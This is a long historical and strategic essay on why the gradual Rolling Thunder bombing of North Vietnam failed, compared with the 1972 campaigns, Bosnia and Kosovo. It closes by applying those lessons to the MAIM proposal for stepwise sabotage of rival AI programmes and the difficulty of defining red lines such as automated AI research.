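Ho Chi Minh took the same position in his letter to Johnson of 15 February 1967. He accused the United States of war crimes, wrote that the Vietnamese people would never accept talks under the threat of bombs, and demanded an unconditional end to the bombing before any talks. Hanoi published the exchange the following month, so he was also writing for foreign readers and could hardly have described the bombing as mild. The letter is good evidence of his terms, but we can learn little from it about his private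 opinion of Johnson.

### How the signals went astray

The political scientist Wallace Thies argued in *When Governments Collide* (1980) that coercion by careful signals expects too much of governments. Many officials with different purposes made American policy, so Washington could not match its words to its actions closely enough. Even a receptive government in Hanoi would have struggled to understand the resulting messages, and Hanoi's leaders interpreted them in light of their own plans and disputes. The signals could therefore fail even if nobody in Hanoi mistook restraint for weakness.

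The Seaborn contacts support Thies's argument. In the spring of 1964 a State Department official drafted a precise offer. All fighting in the South had to stop within a week, or the United States would begin air and naval attacks on the North. If the fighting stopped, Hanoi would get food aid, trade and diplomatic recognition, and within a year the United States would cut its force in the South to 350 advisers. Seaborn received only a more general outline about America's dwindling patience and the benefits of peaceful coexistence.

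In August Washington asked Seaborn to end by saying that Hanoi knew what it must do to restore peace and that the United States would be watching its response. He left out both points on instructions, presumably from Ottawa. In December he took no new message, because American officials thought it was Hanoi's turn to speak. One of them admitted a year later that Hanoi might have been waiting for Washington.

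During the bombing pause of May 1965, Rusk sent Hanoi a note saying that the halt might be "misunderstood as an indication of weakness" and that, if so, the United States would have to prove its determination more clearly than ever once the pause ended. Nikolai Firyubin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, heard only a threat of renewed and wider attacks, and gave this as one reason for objecting to the message. The American ambassador in Moscow, Foy Kohler, told Washington that the wording was "simply inviting rebuff" and proposed a shorter text that asked Hanoi for similar restraint. Washington kept the original wording and sent the note through the British consul in Hanoi, but it was returned again.

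Messages also changed on the way to Washington. A French official first described Bo's approach of 18 May as a clear response to the pause. The formal French account, given the next day, showed that Bo had left open the main question of whether Hanoi required Washington to accept the Four Points before any talks.

Paul Robinson, a British officer, argues in an essay for the Royal Air Force's historical branch that Hanoi may have mistaken the first strikes for one-off punishments, like the February reprisals, and hardened its resolve before realising that a coercive campaign had begun. This is possible for the first days of March, but the misunderstanding cannot have lasted long, since by the end of the month the Central Committee was discussing a much wider war.

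### Decisions made before the bombing

North Vietnam's most important military decision of these years, to send regular army units south, came too early for Rolling Thunder's restraint to explain it. *Time of Decision*, another part of the State Department review, concludes that Hanoi probably decided in the spring of 1964 and that the first units arrived late that autumn. The Pentagon's historians thought the units began preparing in April and set out in August. The Tonkin raids may have hastened their departure, but the units had already been preparing for about four months. By the end of March 1965, most of three regiments had reached the northern provinces of South Vietnam.

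When American officials debated the bombing, they did not know that Hanoi had already sent regular troops to South Vietnam. The State Department's analysts had predicted that Hanoi would probably send them if the bombing began. Washington found out only in March that they were already there.

Historians disagree about how willingly Hanoi went to war, and Asselin describes its leaders as reluctant. On 2 January 1965 the Politburo was still calling for "big efforts" to prevent a wider war. The leadership thought it would need most of the year to purge and retrain the party, and it also wanted time to build up the northern economy. The pressure to fight came largely from southern communists, whom the Saigon government had nearly destroyed. According to North Vietnam's official army history, which Asselin cites, party membership in the South fell from 50,000 to 15,000 within months after Diem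 stepped up repression in 1959.

In *Hanoi's War*, Nguyen (2012) puts more of the responsibility on Le Duan and his deputy Le Duc Tho, whom she calls the driving force behind party policy. Le Duan's words support her. In December 1965 he reminded the Central Committee that the party had launched the revolution in the South although Khrushchev disapproved and the Chinese advised waiting. The two accounts are compatible if Hanoi's leaders hoped to win in the South before the Americans arrived in strength. On either account, they had committed themselves to the southern war before they could judge how Johnson would bomb.

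Their refusal to negotiate had other sources as well. Asselin lists several:

- they felt that the Geneva settlement of 1954 had cheated them;
- they feared that southerners would see another compromise as a betrayal;
- they had come to see their war as an example to revolutionaries elsewhere;
- they did not believe that the Americans would bargain seriously.

Le Duan told the Central Committee in a speech that Hanoi would not negotiate until the South Vietnamese army had disintegrated and the American will to fight had been broken. He called this position very secret and said the party had not told even its communist allies about it. Merle Pribbenow, a retired CIA officer who introduced the speech to English readers, concludes that the 1966 peace contacts through Poland had no realistic chance of success unless the Politburo changed its policy.

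Le Duan did allow that Hanoi might at some point talk while still fighting, to restrict American military action, win sympathy abroad and hide its own intentions. He said the right moment would come after greater victories on the battlefield and an agreement among the communist countries, and he did not make the timing depend on how hard the Americans bombed.

These decisions best fit the view that the signals mattered little because Hanoi considered reunification worth the losses. In May 1965 the American embassy in Saigon had suggested that Hanoi might find the damage acceptable for a chance of victory. In April 1966 Le Duan told Chinese leaders that it would not matter if the war delayed socialism in southern Vietnam by 30 or 40 years. He needed their aid, so he had reason to sound resolute. But he had also warned his own Central Committee that mishandling talks could prolong the war and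 cause avoidable deaths. He cared about the losses, and they influenced his methods but not his goal of reunification.

Later testimony mostly supports this. Robinson quotes a North Vietnamese view that the bombing itself was a key reason the peace attempts of 1965 to 1967 failed. In 1997 McNamara went to Hanoi to discuss the war with former adversaries. One lesson Shipler (1997) drew from the meeting, in the *New York Times Magazine*, was that North Vietnam had not been an agent of Soviet or Chinese communism. Its leaders were fighting for their own aims, which American restraint had not created.

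In his interview, Bui Tin described a decision that Hanoi based on perceived American weakness, but it dates from 1975, years after Rolling Thunder ended. He said that Hanoi attacked Phuoc Long province that January to test President Gerald Ford. When the American B-52s stayed in their hangars, the leadership decided on the offensive that ended the war.

Bui Tin describes one comparable judgment from the Rolling Thunder years. After Johnson turned down Westmoreland's request for 200,000 more troops in 1967, Hanoi concluded that the United States had reached the limit of its commitment and would not call up its reserves. Bui Tin says this encouraged the planning of the Tet Offensive. Hanoi drew this conclusion from the limit on troops, and Johnson had already been loosening the limits on bombing targets for months by July, when Bui Tin says the leadership adopted the plan.

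The published party papers may leave out evidence that Hanoi read the restraint as weakness. Three layers of editors and officials vetted them, and the coverage is uneven from year to year. Asselin calls the volume for 1965 excellent, but the one for 1966, the year of the oil raids, has only 57 documents and was the shortest in the series when he wrote.

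## Would a faster and heavier campaign have succeeded?

A faster and heavier campaign would probably not have succeeded, if success means the independent, non-communist South Vietnam that Johnson wanted. A heavy campaign in 1965 would have struck North Vietnam before it had strong air defences, and would probably have destroyed more and lost fewer aircraft. But the fighting in the South depended so little on the North's factories and ports that their loss was unlikely to end it. Nobody can be certain, because Johnson never tried such a campaign. The closest test is the bombing of 1972, but the war had changed by then.

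The officers who wanted a heavier campaign had several plans. Kort describes a Joint Chiefs plan to attack the 94 targets in four phases over thirteen weeks, and a 28-day plan that General McConnell preferred. Pape, in *Bombing to Win* (1996), reports an early schedule of sixteen days, which planners later extended to 46 to allow for bad weather.

Dense cloud made continuous bombing impossible from September to April, so a campaign that began on 2 March 1965 could hardly have been fast at first, but it could have been a few months later. In 1966 aircraft flew roughly 45 sorties against each newly approved fixed target. At that rate, bombing the 94 targets would have taken about 4,200 sorties, or five weeks at the pace of midsummer 1965.

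### What the officers thought gradualism cost

Sharp wrote in his memoir, which Clodfelter quotes, "Our airpower did not fail us; it was the decision makers." General William Momyer, who commanded Seventh Air Force from 1966 to 1968, made this case most specifically, arguing that in early 1965 North Vietnam had so few radars, guns, missiles and fighters that American aircraft could have destroyed the whole air defense system without significant losses. Officials in Washington refused to allow such an attack because they feared it might bring China or even the Soviet Union into the war.

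The defences then grew quickly. According to Kort, North Vietnam had about 1,400 anti-aircraft guns and 34 old fighters in late 1964. By November 1968 it had more than 8,000 guns, 200 missile sites, over 400 radars and 75 fighters, some of them advanced MiG-21s. Guns brought down 68 per cent of the American aircraft lost in the war.

The argument that gradual bombing gave Hanoi time to build up its air defences is the best-supported part of the officers' case, but it doesn't show that a faster campaign would have succeeded. Early raids on airfields and missile sites would have left most of the anti-aircraft guns, which were mobile and easy for Hanoi's allies to replace. Unless the first weeks of bombing had ended the war, the Americans would still have faced much the same guns in 1966. Pape adds that the defences increased American losses but did not make the targets any harder to destroy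 eventually.

The slow pace also gave North Vietnam time to prepare, as Bui Tin later confirmed. Huggins connects this complaint to the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who taught commanders to concentrate their forces, surprise the enemy and finish quickly, because prolonging an attack unnecessarily makes victory harder. Early air power theorists thought aircraft were especially good at all three. Rolling Thunder gave up surprise almost by design, since it was meant to let Hanoi see what was coming.

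Momyer's other main complaint was about supplies. He wanted to close Haiphong and cut the railway from China to stop supplies while they were still in bulk, before the North Vietnamese could divide them among thousands of trucks, boats and bicycles. Kort also cites the strategist C. Dale Walton, who argues, contrary to the usual view, that North Vietnam's lack of industry made it more vulnerable to a blockade than an industrial country would have been, because it made few weapons and had to import them.

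Critics of gradualism often cite McMaster too, but *Dereliction of Duty* is mainly an account of how Johnson and his advisers reached their decisions. According to Kort, McMaster shows that the Joint Chiefs told McNamara as early as January 1964 that graduated pressure could not succeed, and that they wanted to bomb the North and mine its ports. McMaster also blames the chiefs, who quarrelled among themselves and hoped the policy would grow into something stronger. In July 1965 they avoided telling members of the House Armed Services Committee how much force victory would require. This is good evidence that Johnson rejected professional advice, but it doesn't show that the advice was right. Parks's legal argument doesn't settle whether heavier bombing would have worked either.

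### First impressions

Psychology offers another reason to prefer a heavy first blow. Irving Janis's *Air War and Emotional Stress* (1951) found that people who lived through repeated raids in the Second World War without coming close to harm tended to become less afraid, while a narrow escape often made people more afraid. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) argued that people fit new information into what they already believe, and find this easier when it arrives in small pieces than all at once.

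On this reasoning, the mild raids of March 1965 taught Hanoi's leaders that they could bear American bombing. Each later increase was small enough to seem like more of the same, so they never had to reconsider. A sudden attack on Hanoi and Haiphong would have been much harder to reconcile with that belief. Huggins reviews the psychology of decision-making and of air attack, and concludes that gradual bombing can waste much of the shock that aircraft can deliver.

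The theory is plausible, but the evidence from Hanoi fits it poorly. North Vietnam's leaders feared an invasion within the first month and later evacuated much of their capital, so they had not come to see the bombing as harmless. Jervis's argument could also weaken the officers' case. Le Duan treated even the arrival of a large American army as a sign of American failure, and he could have explained a devastating air raid the same way. Janis studied the fear people felt under bombing, which is different from a committee's decision to abandon a war.

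### Pape: too little to threaten

Pape thinks the speed of the bombing made little difference, because no plan available to Johnson could have coerced Hanoi while it fought a guerrilla war. In Pape's view, North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 was almost immune to both punishment and denial.

North Vietnam had little industry to lose. Industry produced only about 12 per cent of a national product of $1.6 billion in 1965, or roughly $190 million, which was less than that year's estimated Soviet and Chinese aid. The Joint Chiefs at first found only eight industrial installations to list. The leadership was also accepting enormous losses on the battlefield, so it was unlikely to give in to protect its factories. Estimates of communist dead between 1965 and 1974 run from 600,000 to 950,000, and even the lower figure is about 3 per cent of the pre-war population.

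The military strategy was just as hard to damage from the air. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* estimates that communist forces in the South needed 380 tons of supplies a day, of which only 34 had to come from outside. Their battalions fought on average one day in thirty. Clodfelter writes that seven 2½-ton trucks could have carried the 34 tons. At their rated load it would have taken fourteen, which is still very few. Even the 180 tons a day that the JASON scientists allowed for was a small fraction of what North Vietnam imported.

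The main objection, which Kort reports, is that this view describes the early 1960s, before large North Vietnamese units arrived with heavy weapons and much greater supply needs. The insurgency was indeed changing, and the Tet Offensive showed that it could store supplies for a major attack. But most of the fighting stayed small. Pape notes that by 1967 more than 96 per cent of engagements involved a company or less, and that the communists started 88 per cent of them. They could fight less when supplies ran short, which a regular army defending a front cannot easily do.

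### Had Johnson already tried it?

Pape argues that Rolling Thunder tested every serious proposal in turn. In the spring and summer of 1965, the bombing moved gradually towards industrial targets in order to threaten them. From August 1965 to September 1966 it concentrated on supply routes, with 93 per cent of the effort going to armed reconnaissance. From August to October 1967 it came close to the Air Force's "sharp knock". The Air Force had allowed eight to ten weeks for its plan, and the assault took about twelve. By November aircraft had reportedly hit all but five of the targets on the Joint Chiefs' list, but Hanoi had not changed its policy.

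The assault is useful evidence about the effect of heavy damage, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a sudden attack. North Vietnam had by then spent two and a half years preparing, which is what the officers complained about. The assault was also less concentrated than Pape suggests, because Washington put the centre of Hanoi off limits again in late August and the port of Haiphong stayed open throughout.

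Momyer's own testimony supports Pape's argument about the supply routes. When he was asked in the Senate that summer whether he needed more aircraft, he replied that his forces were "operating at about maximum effort" and that adding to them would not significantly increase the disruption. However, he wanted better targets, and his answer is not evidence of what attacks on the port would have done.

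Pape's book describes a faster campaign, in Korea. American B-29s began bombing North Korea's five main industrial centres on 31 July 1950. They ran out of targets in under three months and stopped on 27 October, with no perceptible effect on the course of the war. North Korea was small, poorly defended and supplied by the same two allies as North Vietnam. But American troops were overrunning the country by October, so its leaders had little chance to respond to the bombing, and China then entered the war for its own reasons.

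### What closing Haiphong might have done

Closing the port was the most important part of the heavier campaign that Johnson never tried. In February 1967 Pentagon analysts estimated that North Vietnam could import 17,200 tons a day, and that unrestricted bombing and mining would cut this capacity to 7,200. Its actual imports were 4,200 tons a day according to Pape, or 5,700 according to *The Air Wars in Vietnam*. On either figure, the country could still have imported everything it needed.

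The events of 1972 suggest that the analysts were too pessimistic. That year the United States mined North Vietnam's ports and attacked its railways. By Pape's figures, imports by land fell from 160,000 tons a month to 30,000, and imports by sea fell from 250,000 tons a month to almost nothing. That left little more than 1,000 tons a day, between a sixth and a quarter of the 1967 level. Some of the drop was due to laser-guided bombs, which were not available in 1965 and made bridges much easier to destroy. Still, mining Haiphong in 1965 would probably have hurt North Vietnam far more than the 1967 estimate implies.

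A faster and heavier campaign probably would not have stopped the war in the South. A thousand tons of imports a day is almost thirty times the 34 tons a day that the southern forces needed from outside, and more than five times the JASON figure. North Vietnam also had to feed its people and supply its air defences from those imports, so the margin was smaller, but the leadership could have supplied the South first.

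It is also somewhat uncertain what a blockade would have kept out. Walton says that mining the ports would have all but ended Soviet supply. Pape writes that military goods came overland through China. If so, closing Haiphong would mostly have cut off fuel, trucks, food and machinery. The two accounts are partly about different goods, since Haiphong handled most of the country's imports by weight and weapons were a small part of those imports. To stop the weapons, American aircraft would have had to keep the railway and roads from China closed for months.

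Clodfelter thinks that only attacks on people or food might have hurt the North's war effort, and notes that none of Johnson's advisers proposed them. Pape doubts that even these would have worked. Only 10 per cent of the population lived in large towns, and many of them had left. A Defense Department paper estimated that breaching the river dikes would destroy about 20 per cent of the rice crop, even at high water. McConnell called bombing the dikes "a pretty fruitless operation", although he wanted a much heavier campaign.

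### Clodfelter: the wrong aims and the wrong doctrine

Clodfelter agrees with Pape that a heavier Rolling Thunder would probably have failed, but he explains the failure differently, beginning with Johnson's negative objectives, such as keeping China out of the war. The more weight Johnson gave these objectives, the less he allowed his aircraft to do.

Even so, Clodfelter (1987), in *Air Power and Limited War*, treats the restrictions as only one cause of the campaign's failure. The others include the monsoon, poor military management, the guerrilla war's small supply needs and the air commanders' belief that destroying vital industries would destroy an enemy's ability and will to fight.

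That belief dated back to the 1930s, when the Army's Air Corps Tactical School taught that the parts of a modern economy were so interdependent that bombers could bring it down by destroying a few essential ones. American airmen thought the bombing of Germany and Japan had largely proved this right. They then prepared for nuclear war with the Soviet Union and assumed that an air force ready for that could handle any smaller war. According to *The Air Wars in Vietnam*, many of them took "modern" nations to mean all nations, and looked for the vital parts of North Vietnam, a farming country.

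Many air commanders also drew a different lesson from the Cuban missile crisis than McNamara did. He remembered careful, gradual pressure, while they remembered that the threat of nuclear bombers had made the Soviet Union back down. They reasoned that a threat that had worked on Moscow ought to work on Hanoi.

Clodfelter's most serious objection to the heavier campaign is that even if it had forced Hanoi to abandon the war, the Viet Cong would probably have fought on against the South Vietnamese government, which bombing the North could not improve.

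If Kort is right that the insurgency relied heavily on northern infiltrators, a defeat for Hanoi would have badly weakened the insurgency. Yet infiltrators already in the South would not have disappeared when the bombing stopped, and South Vietnam's government was barely functioning in the spring of 1965. A North Vietnamese withdrawal would have given the South time, but it is hard to say how much, or whether its generals would have used it well.

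Pape and Clodfelter differ more over Johnson's restrictions. Clodfelter thinks they hampered the campaign but were not decisive. Pape calls it a myth that civilian control ruined the interdiction campaign, because by 1966 pilots could attack traffic across almost all of North Vietnam. This disagreement affects how each interprets the 1972 bombing, for which Nixon removed most of the restrictions.

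### The bombing of 1972

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with 120,000 troops and more than 600 tanks and artillery pieces. President Richard Nixon, who had taken office in 1969, had by then withdrawn nearly all American combat troops. He first responded with a gradual bombing campaign called Freedom Train. Its raids started near the border and reached the 20th parallel by the end of April. B-52s also struck Haiphong's fuel stores once, as a warning. On 2 May Le Duc Tho told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Hanoi would not pull back.

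On 8 May Nixon announced the mining of the ports, and two days later he began Linebacker, a campaign of heavy attacks on railways, bridges, fuel and depots throughout the North. By June the invasion had stalled. On 8 October Tho dropped Hanoi's demand for a coalition government in Saigon, and within two weeks the two sides had agreed terms.

South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, refused to sign the agreement because it left North Vietnamese troops in his country. Hanoi also began to back away from it. In Linebacker II, from 18 to 29 December, B-52s and other aircraft dropped 20,000 tons of bombs, mainly around Hanoi and Haiphong. North Vietnam counted 1,623 civilians killed. The defenders shot down fifteen B-52s. Hanoi returned to the talks, and the parties signed the Paris agreement on 27 January 1973.

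Many officers thought this settled the question. Kort quotes Douglas Pike, a leading American expert on the Vietnamese communists, who said in 1983 that an assault like the December bombing in 1965 might have ended the war "within a matter of months, even weeks." Nixon said in 1988 that his greatest mistake as president was not bombing this way in 1969.

The trouble is how much else had changed:

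| | 1965–1968 | 1972 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighting in the South | Mostly small guerrilla actions | Invasion with tanks and heavy artillery |
| Viet Cong | Most of the communist force | Badly weakened since Tet |
| American terms | Hanoi must give up the southern war | Ceasefire, with northern troops staying in the South |
| North Vietnam's ports | Open | Mined from May |
| China and the Soviet Union | Might enter the war | Improving relations with Washington |
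| Weapons | Mostly unguided bombs | Laser-guided bombs and B-52s over Hanoi |

Pape attributes the result to the change in the fighting. An invading army used several thousand tons of fuel and ammunition a day, compared with a few hundred for the communist forces in 1968. It also could not slow down when supplies ran low. At An Loc, a besieged town north of Saigon, the attackers fired about 8,000 shells a day in April and fewer than 300 by early June.

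*Breaker of Armies*, an article in *International Security*, rejects much of this account. It argues that the Linebacker campaigns did little to stop the invasion or win concessions, and instead credits air attacks in support of South Vietnamese troops. The timing gives this argument some support. The sieges were failing by June, only about a month after the mining, and at the end of June American intelligence still thought the invaders had two months of supplies. The shortages at An Loc probably owed more to strikes on nearby depots and roads than to mines in Haiphong harbour. If so, 1972 is even weaker evidence that heavy bombing of the North would have won the war in 1965.

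Clodfelter puts more weight on what Nixon asked for. Johnson had wanted a South Vietnam that would last, while Nixon wanted the American prisoners back and a South Vietnam that would survive for a "decent interval" after the Americans left. Hanoi could accept Nixon's terms without giving up its goal of reunification, and it conquered the South in 1975.

Pape answers that easier terms cannot explain the timing. In early May Hanoi refused to discuss a ceasefire that would have left it holding more territory, including the provincial capital of Quang Tri, than it held when it accepted one in October. By October its prospects on the battlefield had also worsened. This shows that the terms were not enough by themselves, but they may still have mattered, since Hanoi might have fought on in October if Nixon had also insisted that its troops leave.

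Clodfelter and Pape can also both be right about the change in relations with Moscow and Beijing, because they look at different effects of it. Clodfelter argues that better relations left Nixon free to bomb and mine. Pape finds no evidence that the communist powers pushed Hanoi to settle after the invasion began. The Soviet Union kept up its aid, and China increased its own in June.

The most useful comparison is probably between Freedom Train and Linebacker, both in 1972, but even it cannot separate the effect of heavier raids on the North from the effect of losing battles in the South. The American terms, the weapons and relations with China barely changed between April and June. The gradual bombing failed, and Hanoi became more flexible after the heavy bombing, which seems to support the officers. However, the ground war changed at almost the same time as the bombing. The invasion was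 winning in April and had stopped by July.

The December 1972 bombing did not produce the kind of victory that Pike imagined for 1965. The January 1973 agreement differed little from the October draft, so the bombing brought Hanoi back to terms it had already accepted. It may have been meant to persuade Thieu as much as the Politburo.

### Would China have entered the war?

A heavier campaign in 1965 would also have carried a risk that Nixon no longer faced. Rusk and McNamara warned Johnson against the air commanders' three-week plan because they could not predict how Moscow and Beijing would react. Rusk had been in charge of East Asian affairs at the State Department in 1950, when Washington misjudged China's intentions in Korea.

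China gave fairly clear signals about what would bring it into the war. In February 1965 the American journalist Edgar Snow published an interview in which Mao Zedong indicated that Chinese armies would fight only if the United States attacked China. That April, Premier Zhou Enlai asked Pakistan's president to tell Washington that China would not start a war with the United States, but that American bombing of China would mean a war without limits. Most of the evidence on Chinese decisions emerged much later, but these signals were available when Johnson was choosing his targets.

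Kort also cites the historian Chen Jian, who found that Beijing set limits on its support in June 1965. It told Hanoi that the Vietnamese would have to fight for themselves, with Chinese aid, as long as the war stayed in its "current status", which meant American troops in the South and only bombing in the North. Walton concludes from such evidence that American leaders were held back by their own fear of risk and could have escalated with considerable confidence.

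China sent troops to North Vietnam, where they repaired transport links and manned anti-aircraft guns, but they did not fight in the South. Chen, using Chinese sources, gave a total of about 320,000 between 1965 and 1969, with a peak of about 170,000 in 1967. American bombs killed some of them, but Beijing did not widen the war, even after heavy raids near its border in 1967 and the mining of North Vietnam's ports in 1972.

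This evidence suggests that China was unlikely to attack deliberately in response to bombing alone, but it is a weaker guide to how China would have responded to a sudden, heavy campaign in 1965. "Current status" described a war in which American aircraft had barely touched the area around Hanoi, and Beijing never said whether wrecking the capital and closing its port within a month would have changed that status. The raids of 1967 came after two years of small steps, each of which gave China time to see that no invasion was coming. The bombing of 1972 took place after Nixon had visited Beijing. If a heavy campaign in 1965 had brought North Vietnam close to collapse, China would have faced a decision it never had to make during the actual war.

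Walton is probably right that the risk was low, and Johnson could have gone somewhat further than he did in 1965. But even a small risk of another war with China was hard to justify for a campaign that would probably not have achieved what he wanted.

### Bosnia and Kosovo

Gradualism alone may not explain why Rolling Thunder failed, because a later gradual campaign appeared to succeed. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia gradually for 78 days, and the country's president, Slobodan Milosevic, gave up control of the province of Kosovo. That case led Huggins to take up the subject. Huggins argues that governments will sometimes bomb gradually whether or not their air forces like it, because allies have to agree on each step, aircraft take time to arrive, or voters will not support more.

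Huggins's main example of a successful graduated campaign is Bosnia. NATO aircraft policed a no-fly zone there from 1993 and carried out occasional strikes, then attacked Bosnian Serb forces for about three weeks in August and September 1995 in Operation Deliberate Force. Peace talks followed. Huggins calls the campaign a model for future ones because the military worked within broad political limits and by then had weapons precise enough to send a message.

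Bosnia can equally support the case for a faster, heavier campaign. Two years of minor strikes had not ended the war, and the talks came after a short, intense campaign, Operation Deliberate Force. Which side the example supports depends on whether Deliberate Force counts as the last step of a gradual escalation or as the moment when NATO abandoned gradualism.

In his 2022 article *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape credits the combination of aircraft and armies. While NATO bombed command posts, units and bridges, about 100,000 Croat and Bosnian Muslim troops were attacking a Bosnian Serb army of 50,000. The Serbs needed to concentrate their forces to stop the ground offensive, and the bombing made that difficult. In Kosovo, Pape thinks Milosevic gave in mainly because he feared an invasion. NATO had placed more than 35,000 combat troops on the province's borders and was widening roads in Albania to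 supply them. Pape admits that Kosovo is the one case in a century where punishing civilians may have worked.

Hanoi faced nothing similar. Johnson had repeatedly promised not to invade North Vietnam, and the American army in the South was fighting an enemy that could usually avoid battle. Unlike Serbia, North Vietnam also had two allies willing to replace its losses or fight for it. Huggins himself blames the Cold War, along with American mistakes, for the failure in Vietnam.

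The other failed campaign in Huggins's study, Israel's bombing of Egypt in the War of Attrition of 1969–70, shows how much a powerful ally can matter. It also escalated over time. The milder early attacks did not bring the Soviet Union into the fighting, but the heavier raids deep into Egypt in early 1970 led it to send missile crews and pilots to defend the country.

### The statistical evidence

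A few cases chosen for their interest can support almost any theory, so a larger set is more useful. Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, collected all the attempts they could identify to coerce a country through air power between 1917 and 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their totals, in which 19 of 53 attempts succeeded, or 36 per cent. Their definition of coercion includes threats to inflict pain as well as actual bombing.

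Horowitz and Reiter used a statistical model to test whether the success of coercive bombing depended on the target's military weaknesses, its type of government, or a demand that it change its leaders. Coercion worked more often when the target's military strategy was vulnerable to air attack. Neither the vulnerability of its civilians nor its type of government made a measurable difference.

That result supports Pape's explanation of Vietnam, though the two studies aren't fully independent because they cover many of the same campaigns. It also gives little support to either side in the argument between Johnson and his generals. McNamara wanted to threaten North Vietnam's industry and McConnell wanted to destroy it, but both expected Hanoi to care enough about the loss to stop fighting. Horowitz and Reiter did not test whether bombing works better when it comes suddenly, which would be difficult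 to do with only 53 cases that differ in almost every other respect.

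## What does the case warn of for stepwise attacks on AI programmes?

Rolling Thunder suggests two dangers in attacking an AI programme in small steps. The country that owns it gets time to protect it, and may never learn what it has to stop doing. The comparison is limited, though, because a strike on a data centre could delay a project even if its owner never changed its mind, and an attacker facing a nuclear-armed opponent would have better reasons for caution than Johnson had.

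The best-known plan for such attacks is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would not let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect states to threaten to disable any rival project that seems likely to give its owner dominance, and they want governments to make this stand-off more orderly.

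The plan's main tool is an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and then to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. States would explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that a rival could back down early and would not mistake a limited attack for the start of a general war. The plan also calls for building large data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and for inspections that would reduce the need for spying.

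The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics who took the comparison too literally. They write that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on disrupting a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. No published work appears to compare MAIM with Rolling Thunder, so the parallels and contrasts with Vietnam here are inferences.

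### What the opponent stands to lose

MAIM is deterrence as long as the rival has not begun the work it is warned against. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies already plan to automate their own research. A state that objected would often be asking them to stop, slow down or admit inspectors. This is compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence.

Hanoi held out because it valued reunification more than its factories. A government might value superintelligence at least as much if it expected to be permanently secure with it, or subjugated if it came second. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a mere delay would deter anyone who saw the stakes that way. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a project's owner loses about as much by halting it as by having it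 sabotaged, since the programme is lost either way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing the project is worth 100 to its owner and the remaining work costs 10. If sabotage stops the project with probability *p*, carrying on is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10 on average. Halting is worth 0, so the owner does better to halt only when *p* is above 90 per cent.

| Invented case | Chance of being stopped must exceed |
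| --- | --- |
| Starting values | 90% |
| Finishing is worth 1,000 | 99% |
| Halting brings a benefit of 40 | 50% |
| Being stopped brings further damage of 50 | 60% |

The third case might arise if the rival agreed to halt too. MIRI worries about the last case. Threatening only the AI project is a form of denial, and if sabotage is unreliable, the attacker will be tempted to add punishment by threatening other things the opponent values. Rolling Thunder's targets expanded in a similar way, from supply routes towards steelworks and power plants.

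Real governments may be more cautious than this calculation assumes. MIRI accepts that risk-averse leaders might give up a project at lower odds of losing it, but fear of a rival getting there first would push them the other way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Threats tied to the most dangerous methods could steer it towards safer ones, and protecting its project would leave it less money for research.

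### A demand that both sides can recognise

The central demand on Hanoi, to give up the war in the South, was clear enough, but it was much less clear which smaller concession would have spared the next target. In a stepwise attack on an AI programme, even the central demand is hard to define.

Hendrycks and Khoja give one example of a red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development fully autonomously. They distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists people. An earlier version of the argument, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* in TIME, extends the threat to any "destabilizing AI project", which leaves much more room for dispute.

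Wildeford and Delaney, writing as researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI has no equivalent of an unmistakable nuclear launch. A leading country could move towards superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. MIRI makes the same objection and adds that a line drawn at fully automated research comes very late, because by then the project might need little more time to produce a decisive weapon.

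Recent evidence from inside an AI company supports the critics. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. This gradual shift from assistance towards automation makes it hard to decide where to set a red line.

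The study also shows how hard progress is to measure. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks put the new pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. A foreign intelligence service might steal documents that METR never saw, but it would still have to interpret them.

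Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics ask for too much precision. They point out that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to react. They also want governments to keep clarifying their limits in talks.

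Hendrycks and Khoja's example supports ambiguity about the response better than ambiguity about the forbidden act. A government knows when it is attacking another country's power grid, even if it cannot predict the retaliation. But an AI company that gives its models more of the research each month may not know when a foreign government will decide it has crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja concede part of this, agreeing that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people) would be useless.

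Proponents of stepwise attacks on AI programmes write that if talks fail, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". Johnson's advisers hoped their early raids would send much the same message, but Hanoi could rarely have connected a particular raid to something it had done.

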